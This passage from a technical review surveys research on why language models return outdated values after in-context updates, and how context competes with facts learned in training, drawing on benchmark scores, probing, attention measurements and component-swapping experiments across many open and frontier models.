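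Some of the scores look odd. The 3-billion version of Llama 3.2 did worse on retroactive interference than the 1-billion version, and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5-mini on proactive interference. Five models from three companies have a retroactive score of exactly 162.5. The highest score is 186.4, so 162.5 is not the maximum for every model. Perhaps some models were tested on a shorter range of loads, in which case their scores are not comparable with the others.

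The proposed mechanisms are also inferences from behaviour. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that larger models resist retroactive interference because they have more dimensions, so new associations overwrite less of the old ones. Cache entries don't change, so overwriting could occur only in later vectors that summarise several readings. For proactive interference, they report that at 200 or more updates some models scored above 85% in one session and below 5% in the next. They attribute this to softmax attention going entirely to either early or recent values. But softmax weights change gradually with the attention scores, and a model that misunderstood the task in some sessions would produce the same split.

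A correlation of about 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variance unshared. Some of that is probably noise, since a model can't be scored precisely if its results vary widely between sessions. The data are therefore compatible with a common weakness plus something specific to each direction, but they don't establish either a single capacity or two independent processes.

### Interference between facts that do not conflict

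Earlier researchers had found interference even when no fact replaced another. *In-context Interference in Chat-based Large Language Models* (Coleman, Hurtado and Lomonaco, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on a growing series of two-sentence stories about people moving between places. Every person had a unique name, and the model could answer the question about each story when it saw that story alone. With eight stories in the context, accuracy was about 75%. Eight stories averaging 19 tokens each are far too little text for dilution to be a likely cause.

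Shortening the old stories to summaries did not help. Keeping only the latest six stories helped, but it removed older ones that a user might need. Coleman and colleagues suspected that the model's own earlier answers, which stayed in the context, were part of the problem. They tested only one model, and because they sampled its answers, some of the errors may have been due to chance.

*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) compared the effects of length and similarity more directly. A model read ten facts, then either repetitions of the nursery rhyme *Humpty Dumpty* or ten more facts that did not contradict the first ten. The added facts reduced recall much more than the rhyme did, and reduced it most when they were about the same people. A discrimination limit, unlike dilution by unrelated text, predicts this pattern.

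### Rounding the weights

*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) compared each model with a copy of itself after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Comparisons between different models can't isolate a cause, because models differ in many ways at once. Each prompt contained updates to one attribute of one person, such as mood or occupation, and the model had to give the latest value. For each model, the table shows accuracy at the number of updates that gave the most informative results.

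| Model | Updates | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

The losses at 4 bits were statistically clear in all three models, and the smaller losses at 8 bits were statistically clear in Mistral and Phi. At every precision, more than 99% of the errors were old values of the same attribute. Rounding increased these errors from 21.5% of all answers at 16 bits to 24.6% at 4 bits, but the old values came from about the same distance back in the list.

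Even in the 16-bit results, accuracy was already low when a model had to report only one value, so interference doesn't depend on asking for many keys. The prompts had at most a few hundred tokens, and the models always output their most likely token. The size of the word lists capped the number of updates, which suggests that values did not repeat. If so, a wrong answer means that either the current value did not have the highest attention score, or the old words were similar enough for their contributions to add up in favour of one of them.

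Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati think that rounding a model's weights blurs the differences between similar words. They found that the penalty for 4-bit weights grew with the number of updates when the values were words, but shrank slightly when they were numbers. This fits a discrimination limit, but the evidence is indirect. Numbers were also hard to keep apart, with interference reducing average accuracy from about 100% to between 65% and 70%. Across all words and numbers, Phi did better at 4 bits (59.5%) than at 16 (57.2%), and worst at 8 (53.0%). Rounding therefore changes which answers a model gives in ways that loss of precision alone doesn't explain.

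Rounding the output layer as well made no detectable difference, so the damage occurs before the model converts its final vector into a word. Rounding leaves the number of heads, the width of the keys and the number of cache entries unchanged. It may have made the keys of successive values harder to separate, or disturbed a rule for choosing among keys that were still distinct. The model would give the same outdated value in both cases, and Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati did not measure attention or internal vectors.

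More behavioural tests would not fully remove this ambiguity. If accuracy improves when the old values are less similar, the keys may have become easier to separate, or the learned rule may give dissimilar values less weight. Even if a model fails under every wording of the question, another readout might still recover the current value. Guo and colleagues trained probes on the internal state of models that had just answered with an old value, and the probes could usually still identify the current one.

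## Interpretability: what happens inside a model when it returns an old value

To find out why models return old values, Guo and colleagues looked for the current value in the internal states of open models, measured where attention went, and changed parts of the computation to see whether the answer changed.

### Errors that depend on old values

The simplest prompts assign a number to a variable, reassign it several times, and fill the remaining lines with unrelated text. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the variable had only one assignment. With two old values, its accuracy was 91% in prompts of 20 lines and 70% in prompts of 80 lines. With eight old values, accuracy was 51% and 38%, respectively. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable.

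The errors clearly require old values in the context, but dilution by unrelated lines doesn't explain why the errors were more common in longer contexts, because dilution shouldn't favor an old value over the current one. However, the extra lines also change the distances between the assignments and the question, which can change the attention scores under rotary encoding.

Larger models could handle more updates. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o returned an old value in seven of 50 prompts and made no other errors. It made no errors in the matched prompts without updates. With 256 old values in a long dialogue, it returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first.

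Old-value errors are less dominant on other tests. On BABILong, which hides facts in long texts, only 1.4% of errors exactly matched an earlier state of the thing in question. On a test where models track the contents of boxes, the figure was 25.9%. The share also depends on the answer format. On a benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time in both formats, but old values made up 82% of its errors when it wrote its own answer and 29% when it chose from a list.

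### Frontier models on long logs

Guo and colleagues also gave two recent reasoning models a harder task. A log describes 2,048 operations on 16 storage slots. Each valid operation moves the contents of two to four slots around in a cycle, and the model must say what one slot contains at the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 logs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Nine of Opus's responses reached the output limit before giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt simply listed the final contents.

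This contrast shows that the models can read a stated value, but it provides little evidence about whether they select among old ones. The log never states the answer, so a model has to work it out through a long chain of moves. In one log that Opus got wrong, it traced an item backwards correctly through 210 moves and then misread an operation. If relevant moves are as frequent in the rest of the log, the whole log contains about 280 of them. A model that got each one right 99.7% of the time would complete only about 43% of such traces without a mistake.

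Thirteen of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but this is weak evidence that Opus was returning old values. A slot's contents change about as often as an item moves, and there are only 16 items. By the end, nearly every item will have been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would count as an old value.

Strong models did well when a task had many revisions but no such chain. On booking and scheduling problems with revised constraints, four reasoning models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Their remaining responses were unusable for other reasons, such as a wrong format or a cut-off answer.

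### Which old value comes back

When Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value in the simple prompts, it favoured the one just before the current value. With two old values, it returned the more recent one in all 54 old-value errors. With eight, it returned the most recent in 44% of these errors, compared with 12.5% expected from random choice. Three larger models with 64 old values returned the most recent one in 43% to 64% of their old-value errors, although these figures come from only 34 errors in total. None of these models returned the first value.

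Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers tended to be the first value. The number of updates can't explain the disagreement, because both results include prompts with exactly three values. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so the preference probably depends on the prompt, the model or both. Wang and Sun's results agree with the preference for recent values at low loads.

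A later mention of an old value can override both tendencies. Guo and colleagues ran most of their internal tests on preference dialogues, half of which contained a remark such as "I am still thinking about jazz" shortly before the question. When a dialogue contained several old values, the one repeated in the remark accounted for at least 94.5% of old-value answers in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

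### Is the current value still available?

Chattaraj and Raj borrow a distinction from research on human memory. New material can overwrite a memory that has not yet stabilised, or stored memories can compete when a person tries to recall one of them. They attribute proactive interference to competition at recall. If they are right, the current value should still be in the model when it answers with an old one.

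Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 constructed dialogues in which a user revises preferences about meals, music and learning styles. The model gave the current preference in 471 dialogues and an old one in 589. They trained a linear probe to identify the current value among 21 candidates from the model's final-layer state at the answer position, and tested it only on dialogues not used to train it.

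On old-value errors, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. A probe trained on shuffled labels gave it only 3.2% to 6.4%. Across all the dialogues, the probe identified the current value 91% of the time in Qwen, while Qwen answered correctly only 39% of the time. The vector from which the model produced a wrong answer therefore usually contained enough information to identify the current value.

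Some information did fade, since after adjustment for prompt length the probe scored about 7 percentage points lower on old-value errors than on correct answers in both models. The difference was 32 points in Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. The earlier *Lost with a Map* found that a probe could barely identify which value was current at the point of decision. Its dialogues were more varied, whereas the prompts here reuse 21 values and a limited set of templates, which makes the current value easier for a probe to learn.

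A probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B prompts that put objects in seven boxes and then change the contents with sentences such as "Remove the jar from Box 2." Probes could detect the removal in the vectors at both "jar" and the box number. Erasing this signal at "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect.

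Guo and colleagues tested whether the final state could support the right answer by pushing it in the direction that the probe associated with the current value. This raised accuracy by 35.5 percentage points more than an equally large random push did in Qwen, and by 70.5 points more in Llama. They had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so the result shows that a late change can alter the output but leaves open whether the model ever uses the information that the probe detects.

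### Where attention goes

To measure selection more directly, Guo and colleagues summed each head's attention to old and current values at the answer position and calculated the old values' share. Averaged over all heads and adjusted for prompt length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in Qwen's old-value errors than in its correct answers. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.8, so there was no clear shift.

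The result for Qwen is also hard to interpret, because the errors and the correct answers came mostly from different kinds of dialogue. About 86% of the errors occurred in dialogues with a late reminder of an old value, while 84% of the correct answers occurred in dialogues without one. The reminder may have changed both the attention and the answer. Llama's attention showed no clear shift on the same dialogues, so a reminder doesn't raise the old values' share of attention in every model.

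A second comparison used pairs of prompts of equal length, one with a conflicting update and one without. In all five models with reliable controls, the update moved attention towards the old value, even when the model still answered correctly. This shift may make an error more likely, but it isn't enough to cause one.

### Swapping parts of the computation

Component replacement can show which internal signals affect the answer, but it requires a successful run that differs as little as possible from the failed one. To create such runs, Guo and colleagues renamed the variables in the earlier assignments of 120 failed prompts. This is like relabelling the old blood-pressure readings in the hospital record as other measurements without changing the numbers. The researchers then copied one component at a time from each successful run into the matching failed one.

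The table shows how much of the difference between the two runs each replacement restored, measured by the model's preference for the current value over the old one. A negative number means the replacement strengthened the preference for the old value.

| Component replaced in Qwen2.5-7B | Difference restored |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
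| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | −21.3% |
| Keys of all assignments | 11.1% |
| Query at the answer position | 11.2% |

The figure for late states is high partly because the model computes its answer from the last of them. The result for the keys is better evidence about the cause. In the successful run, the old values' keys belong to differently named variables, so they no longer match the question. These keys restore half the difference, which suggests that the old values compete because their keys match the queried variable.

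Replacing the current value's key with the one from the successful run made the error worse. This value is an update in the failed run but the first for its variable in the successful run, so the replacement may have removed a sign that the value was an update. If so, the model had recorded some of the information it needed to choose correctly, but not enough to outweigh the old values.

Selecting the latest value also seems to involve different heads from copying a value when there are no competing values. Guo and colleagues ranked Qwen's heads by how well they did each task. Only two of the top eight heads for selecting the latest value were among the top sixteen for copying, and the two rankings had almost no correlation across all heads (−0.02). A model that can find a single fact in a long document may therefore still be bad at choosing among successive values.

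### Two heads in a small model

Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads, few enough to test individually. Guo and colleagues used one set of prompts to identify heads that promoted old values, then removed those heads on another set. This corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors, compared with an average of 8.7% for random sets of heads from the same layers. The random sets varied widely, and some corrected nearly 30%.

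Two heads in the same layer show different kinds of failure. In head 10, the current value's attention score was on average 1.70 higher than the strongest old value's when the model answered correctly, and 0.26 lower when it returned an old value. A gap of 0.26 is close to a tie, as a discrimination limit would predict. In head 2, the current value's score was on average 1.86 higher when the model answered correctly, and 6.31 lower when it returned an old value.

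A gap of 6.31 gives the old value about 550 times the weight of the current one, so head 2 separated the keys clearly but ranked them in the wrong order. The value vectors hardly changed in either head, so the information was still available to copy.

The next test traced the ranking in head 2 to what earlier components had written into its keys. Replacing the inputs from twelve of these components with those from successful runs restored 75% of the difference in the final answer, compared with 6% for random inputs. It isn't known whether these inputs represent the order of the updates or something correlated with it.

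### How models find the right entry

Work on binding, or how a model tracks which item belongs to which name, suggests what a head might match on. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes three ways to retrieve an item. Suppose a text says that Ann likes pie and Bob likes jam, and the model must then say what Bob likes. A positional mechanism retrieves the item in the second pair because Bob is in that pair. A lexical mechanism retrieves the item paired with the word "Bob". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to "jam" itself, which an earlier step must have found.

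The lexical mechanism can't select the latest of several readings with the same label, and neither can an induction head without information about order. Tang and colleagues cite a finding from *Mixing Mechanisms* that positional binding is strongest at the beginning and end of the context. This might help explain why some experiments find a bias towards the first value and others a bias towards recent ones, but nobody has shown that it does.

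Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced how models handle a single change. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S, and the model has to say what R contains. The evidence suggests that the model leaves the original pairs alone and redirects the question from R to S when it answers, rather than forming an updated list of contents straight after the swap. The information about the sock came directly from the sentence that first mentioned it.

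In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for the model to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads determined which place in the prompt the model attended to. When Oh and Demberg replaced this group's attention weights with those from a prompt in which the answer was in a different place, the model's output shifted strongly towards the object at that place in the original prompt. Weights from a prompt with different objects in the same places had almost no effect.

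These heads appear to compare a tag in the query with tags in the keys. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the tag in the query changed which pair received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the keys to match reduced this to 12%. In two Llama models, changing the query had little effect and changing the keys had more. Guo's team found much the same when replacing keys and queries in Qwen.

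Such a model could return an old value even with ample attention capacity if an earlier step computed the wrong tag. The results don't show that this happens in old-value errors, because they cover a single swap that most of the models handled almost perfectly.

Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model keeps a running list of box contents. Probes at the last token before the answer detected whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but their accuracy for the location of objects across all seven boxes was below 30% (guessing would give about 12%). The model seemed to gather the relevant information only after the question specified a box.

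It also used a poor rule for removals. The tag on "jar" marked the jar as gone from every box, whichever box the sentence named. This worked on the original test because no object was ever in two boxes. Tang's team then wrote prompts in which the rule would fail. In one, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

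Erasing the tag restored the hat in 66% and 59% of these errors, respectively. The prompts were short and involved only seven boxes, so a learned rule explains the failures better than a shortage of attention. The rule's effect differs between models, since the larger model almost never failed when an object was removed and later put back, while the smaller one failed in 62% of such cases.

### How later text can undo an update

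The cached entry for an update never changes, but later text can still lead the model to return the old value. Guo and colleagues cut dialogues off at several points, asked Pythia-160M the same question at each, and compared its preferences. In the 121 dialogues that ended in an old-value error, the model already favoured the old value immediately after the update in only 39, and began to favour it later in the other 82.

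When the question came immediately after the update, giving the update the key from a dialogue that the model had answered correctly fixed 93% of the errors. The same change fixed only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. A good key for the current value is therefore not enough if later text competes more strongly for attention.

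Over the same stretch of dialogue, a probe's probability for the current value fell from 0.81 to 0.35; with shuffled labels, it was at most about 0.22. The original entry was intact, but information about it at later positions became harder to read. Poor selection and partial loss occur together in this small model, so the clean separation between them in Qwen and Llama may not hold for every transformer.

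The one-layer model that Guo and colleagues analyse shows how position alone could make selection fail, even when no information is lost. Suppose the positional signal repeats every ten tokens. If the current value is one token before the question and the old value is five tokens before it, the odds are about six to one in favour of the current value. If both values are moved five tokens further from the question, the odds reverse, although the values are still in the same order.

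The models gave their most likely answer, so the combined weight of many old values usually wouldn't be enough to cause an error here. A single old value had to outweigh the current one, as happened in the two Pythia heads.

### Redirecting attention

If misplaced attention causes the errors, moving it should correct them. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that scans a dialogue for updates and marks where the current and old values are. They added a number to the current value's attention scores in selected heads and subtracted the same number from the old values' scores. They did this only at the last position in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged.

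For five models, the size of the adjustment depended on the dialogue. In most of these models, it was set to give the current value about 55 times as much attention as all the old values combined. Two other models received a fixed adjustment. For comparison, the team also tried a reminder that stated the current value just before the question. The table shows accuracy on 960 dialogues that they had not used to choose the heads or settings.

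| Model | Adjustment | Original | Redirected attention | Reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 407 of 455 |
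| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% | 13 of 491 |

At least 98% of the originally correct answers stayed correct in every model. Redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect. In the adaptive models, adjusting random heads lowered accuracy on average. Shifting attention towards the old values lowered accuracy in all seven models.

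The method did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers chose heads there by how much their attention differed between errors and correct answers, whereas in the adaptive runs they chose heads by how strongly a small change in attention would affect the answer. The heads with the most misplaced attention may therefore not be the ones that determine the answer. But the researchers adjusted fewer heads in the 14B model, and by a small fixed amount, which could also explain the result. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some random choices of heads produced gains at least as large as the method's.

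The successful cases point to misallocated attention rather than a shortage of attention or information. The weights in each head still sum to 1, so these heads had enough attention to answer correctly once it went to the right place. The intervention also added no information to the value vectors, so the current value can't have been lost.

A discrimination limit could still explain the misallocation. If the keys for 120 and 125 are almost identical, adding 2 to the score of 125 and subtracting 2 from that of 120 creates a gap of 4 that the head could not have produced from those keys. The repair would work equally well if the keys were distinct and the head scored the wrong one higher. Head 2 in Pythia is clearer evidence of this second case, because its scores were far apart before anyone changed them.

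The repair also depends on a program that finds the current value by recognising the fixed wording of the updates, and this program could answer the question by itself. The test dialogues used the same variables, values and templates as the dialogues used to choose the settings. The experiment shows that a model can use the current value once something else has found it, but it doesn't solve the harder task of recognising which value is current.

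### When one bad example misleads a model

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies prompts in which one misleading example competes with several correct ones. Old values, by contrast, often outnumber the current one, which makes their number a natural explanation for the error. In one task, the model must work out from sample calculations what an unknown symbol means, such as addition. The researchers changed one example so that it followed another rule, such as multiplication.

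Across four models and two tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58, and it fell even when seven of eight examples were correct. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B followed that example's rule in 81% of cases. If the model had given every example equal weight, the seven correct ones would have easily outweighed the bad one. The effect also depended on the bad example's position, so the model must have treated some positions in the prompt differently from others.

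Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, but the model's predictions clearly favored one rule only in late layers. The model had therefore represented the correct rule even when it used the wrong one, as with the preference dialogues. But in a prompt with contradictory examples, no update makes one rule obsolete, so giving some weight to the minority rule is less clearly a mistake than returning an old blood-pressure reading.

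Jiao and colleagues identified two groups of heads that might cause the errors. Heads in early and middle layers attended strongly to certain examples and changed their output sharply when those examples were wrong. Heads in late layers lowered their support for the correct rule. Switching off a few heads from either group improved accuracy by up to about 10% in relative terms, while switching off random heads reduced it. The gain never exceeded 2% in Qwen3-4B.

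Half of Qwen3-4B's top twenty late heads were also in its top twenty on a second task, which asked models to learn the meanings of invented words. Switching off the late heads found in that task improved accuracy on the calculations by an average of 3.8% across the models. Late selection therefore seems to rely on some of the same heads in different tasks, but these heads account for only a small part of the errors.

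## Interpretability: when the context displaces facts learned in training

A prompt can also displace an answer that the model learned in training and that the prompt never mentions. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. If the model replies "London", the context has overridden the fact, stored in its weights, that the capital is Warsaw. The weights don't change, and the model still answers "Warsaw" when the false sentence is removed. Users want the model to follow the context when a fact has changed since training, but not when someone has planted a falsehood in the prompt.

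### How the two answers meet

The word "Warsaw" has no position in this prompt, so no head can attend to it. The two answers meet in the residual stream at the last position. Apart from the final normalisation, London's lead over Warsaw is the sum of what each component contributes:

$$\ell_{\text{London}}-\ell_{\text{Warsaw}}=\sum_c o_c\cdot(u_{\text{London}}-u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

Here ℓ is a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, *o_c* is the output of component *c*, and *u* is the vector the model uses to score that word. A component is either an attention head or a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Suppose a head that copies from the context adds 3 to London's lead over Warsaw, while another head and a feed-forward layer that promote the stored fact subtract 2 and 1.5. The total is −0.5, so the model answers Warsaw. *Summing Up the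 Facts* (2024) found that models recall a stored fact by summing several contributions, none of which is sufficient alone.

The copying head could put all its weight on "London" without taking any from the other head, so the two answers don't compete for a fixed total of attention when they come from different heads. They do compete for probability, because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to 1, but converting the scores to probabilities doesn't change their order.

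Attention is still involved in recalling the stored fact. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, tested two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on capitals the models had learned in training. Switching off early feed-forward layers had a large effect on the answer, while switching off late ones had little or none. The early layers probably add facts about a country, such as Poland, to the vectors at its name, and later attention heads retrieve them from there.

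To trace these routes, the team blocked attention from the last position to one part of the prompt at a time. When GPT-2 XL was giving the stored answer, blocking attention to the false capital made that answer more probable, and blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made it less probable. They report setting the blocked weights to zero after the softmax, so no other token gained weight in that layer. Blocking London therefore made Warsaw more probable by removing London's contribution to the weighted sum, without freeing attention for other tokens.

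### Context heads and memory heads

Jin's team took its task from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Yu's team tested models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and measured how much each attention head contributed to one answer's lead over the other. They called heads that favoured the stored capital "memory heads" and heads that favoured the capital in the prompt "in-context heads".

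Pythia-1.4B originally gave the capital from the prompt in 26% of cases and the one learned in training in 43%. Multiplying the value vectors of a single memory head, out of the model's 384 heads, by −0.7 changed these shares to 86.2% and 4%. The answers changed even though that head's attention weights stayed the same. Because the factor is negative, the head lowered the learned capital's score instead of raising it, so the result overstates how much the head normally contributes.

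Making the model give the stored answer was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%, perhaps because the feed-forward layers hold much of the knowledge. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall. The memory head was also specialised, since its output mostly promoted geographical words. On a broader set of facts, the same changes to the heads made both the stored answers and those stated in the context less common.

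In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small chose the false answer (here, "Google") over the true one ("Apple") in 96% of them. Two attention heads in its last two layers supplied about 70% of all heads' contribution in favour of the true answer. Both attended mainly to the false answer and helped the true one mostly by lowering the false answer's score. Multiplying these two heads' attention weights on the false answer by five raised the true answer's share from 4% to 50% of prompts. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

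Neglect of the context can't explain this result, because more attention to the false statement made the models less likely to repeat it. A high attention weight therefore doesn't show which answer a head makes more likely. The fixed total of attention weights may still limit how strongly a suppressing head can act on a word. The experiment multiplied the weights after the softmax, so a head that gave "Google" more than a fifth of its attention ended up with a weight above 1, which is impossible for an ordinary head. But training could produce the same suppression by giving the head larger value vectors.

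The similarity between the true and false answers also mattered. When they were most alike, Pythia-6.9B gave the true one in almost 45% of cases. This resembles a discrimination limit, but the similarity is between two possible outputs, only one of which is in the prompt. Copying "Google" may also raise the score of similar words such as "Apple", which would narrow Google's lead even if the head picked out the right token perfectly.

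Jin and colleagues used the division between heads to control whether a model answered from its training or from the prompt. They set to zero the outputs of heads that worked against the desired source. Averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the share of stored capitals from 49.7% to 93.7% when the desired source was training, and the share of capitals from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8% when it was the prompt. They didn't test how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities.

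### Heads that change roles

The division is less clean when the prompt gives more support for the false answer. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared single false sentences with coherent passages supporting the same falsehood. They ranked heads in Gemma-2B by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the false answer after a single sentence. After a full passage, switching off two of the top four heads, one at a time, lowered that probability by 0.17 and 0.13. A head's effect depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream, so the same head can favour the stored fact in one prompt and the context in another.

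The effects of changing several heads also weren't additive. With a coherent passage in the context, the target answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and switching off three raised it to 0.24, but switching off ten raised it only to 0.14. To avoid this problem, Li, Chen and Tong ran the model twice. They saved the outputs of selected heads in the first run and added scaled copies of them in the second, so changes to early heads couldn't distort the outputs added at later ones.

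Without false text, Gemma-2B answered 78.1% of questions correctly, averaged over six kinds of facts. A false sentence reduced this to 11.3% and a false passage to 0.2%. The two-run method brought accuracy back to 75.3% and 73.4%, respectively, so the facts were still available even when the model almost never gave them. However, the researchers had to decide in advance to favor the stored fact over the context.

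It is also uncertain whether newer models divide the work among their heads as sharply as older ones do. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings of Ortu's team in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. The choice between context and prior knowledge might even be controlled outside any particular head. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who trained models to use either source and found a single direction in one layer's internal state that worked like a dial between the two. The extra training may have helped to create that direction.

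### How training sets the preference

A model can learn to rely on context or on its weights without any change in its number of attention heads. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2025) used word classes to study this choice in BERT-style models, which read text in both directions. In "The happy is dog", the position of "happy" suggests a noun, while memory of the word suggests an adjective. Early in training, probes could distinguish whether a random, meaningless token was in a noun's or an adjective's place. By the end, the probes did no better than chance, because the models had come to rely on what they had memorised about each word.

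The researchers prevented this loss in small models by resetting all the word vectors every 1,000 steps during the first part of training. A model can't rely on memorised words if their vectors keep being erased, so it has to learn from position. After the resets stopped, the model memorised common words but still used context for rare and unseen ones. In GPT-2 large, the researchers replaced about 10% of tokens with random vectors during 2,000 steps of further training. This greatly improved the model's handling of unseen words in a simple logic task, while ordinary further training did not. These tasks involve word classes and logic instead of stored facts, but the results show that training can change the balance between memorised words and context without a change in architecture.

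Frequency has a similar effect on facts. Yu and colleagues found that models were more likely to give the capital they had memorized when the country was common in the training data. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models and found this pattern in 17 of them. Frequency made no difference in Qwen3-32B, the largest model. They suggest that a model trained on far more text may memorize even rare facts well, but they had to estimate frequencies from other text because Qwen's training data isn't public.

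Larger models tended to give stored answers more often, whereas they should follow the context more closely if a shortage of heads or dimensions caused the neglect. Part of the trend arises because small models lack some of the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models had learned none of the book authors in the test, so they had no correct answer to give instead of the false one in the context. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had learned most of the capitals, and how often they gave the stored answer still varied widely.

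On average, the instruction-trained versions of Ministral-3 answered with capitals learned in pretraining 41 percentage points more often than the base versions, while the reasoning versions did so 14 points less often. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question alone changed the share of answers learned in pretraining by up to 95 points. Both effects can occur without any change in how much attention a head has to distribute.

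### Where attention could still run short

The fixed total can matter when one head retrieves both answers. Li, Chen and Tong constructed a small transformer in which a single head in the second layer does this. In the running example, it would attend to "London" to copy the stated answer and to "Poland" to retrieve the stored one. If *s* is the attention score at each word and *g* is how strongly the value vector there promotes its answer, the head favours London when

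$$e^{s_{\text{London}}}\,g_{\text{London}}>e^{s_{\text{Poland}}}\,g_{\text{Poland}}$$

If the attention score for "London" is 1 higher than the score for "Poland", "London" gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The head still promotes Warsaw more than London if the value vector at "Poland" promotes Warsaw three times as strongly as the one at "London" promotes London. Unrelated text reduces both contributions by the same factor, so it can't change which answer this head promotes more.

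Dilution could change the answer if it affected one route more than the other. Suppose a head spreads its attention over a long text and so copies "London" only weakly, while a feed-forward layer at the last position promotes "Warsaw" at full strength. Adding unrelated text between the false sentence and the question should then make "Warsaw" more likely.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested this arrangement by inserting prose about plant cells. In the two smallest Pythia models, adding more prose made answers from the context less common, as dilution predicts. In Pythia-2.8B, however, adding 128 tokens of it raised the share of answers from the context from 29% to 93%. In models from other families, the share fell by as much as 39 percentage points or rose by as much as 23. Dilution may contribute in some models, but it can't explain why the same text has the opposite effect in others.

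True statements about other countries' capitals had a more consistent effect. Nearly all Pythia models answered from the context less often as the inserted text grew longer. This fits a discrimination limit, since these statements have the same form as the false one and their keys may be hard to tell apart from its keys. The statements could also make the model more likely to recall true capitals in general. The experiment didn't measure attention, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

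Unrelated text can also suppress a stored fact when the prompt contains no rival answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study of six models in which adding a passage, relevant or not, led them to disregard their learned answer in over 60% of cases. It attributes this to heads that fail to retain the context and to feed-forward layers that overwrite it with stored knowledge. But both failures should make stored answers more common. A learned habit of looking for the answer in any passage provided would explain the result better, and dilution of the words that normally trigger recall might too.

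Trigger words in the context can affect which fact a model recalls, even when the correct fact is in its weights. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues showed in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024) that GPT-2 places the Eiffel Tower in Chicago after reading that it is not in Chicago. Repeating an instruction not to think of a false answer made several models favour that answer more often. In their theoretical model, a single layer spreads its attention evenly over all the words, and its value matrix retrieves the answer that best fits the average of those words. Unlike neutral words, added clues that point to the wrong answer can change which answer fits best.

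## Measurements of attention in long contexts and attempts to repair it

A model can neglect a fact even when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. For example, it might overlook a penicillin allergy that a long medical note mentions only once. The cause could be position bias or dilution of attention across the rest of the note.

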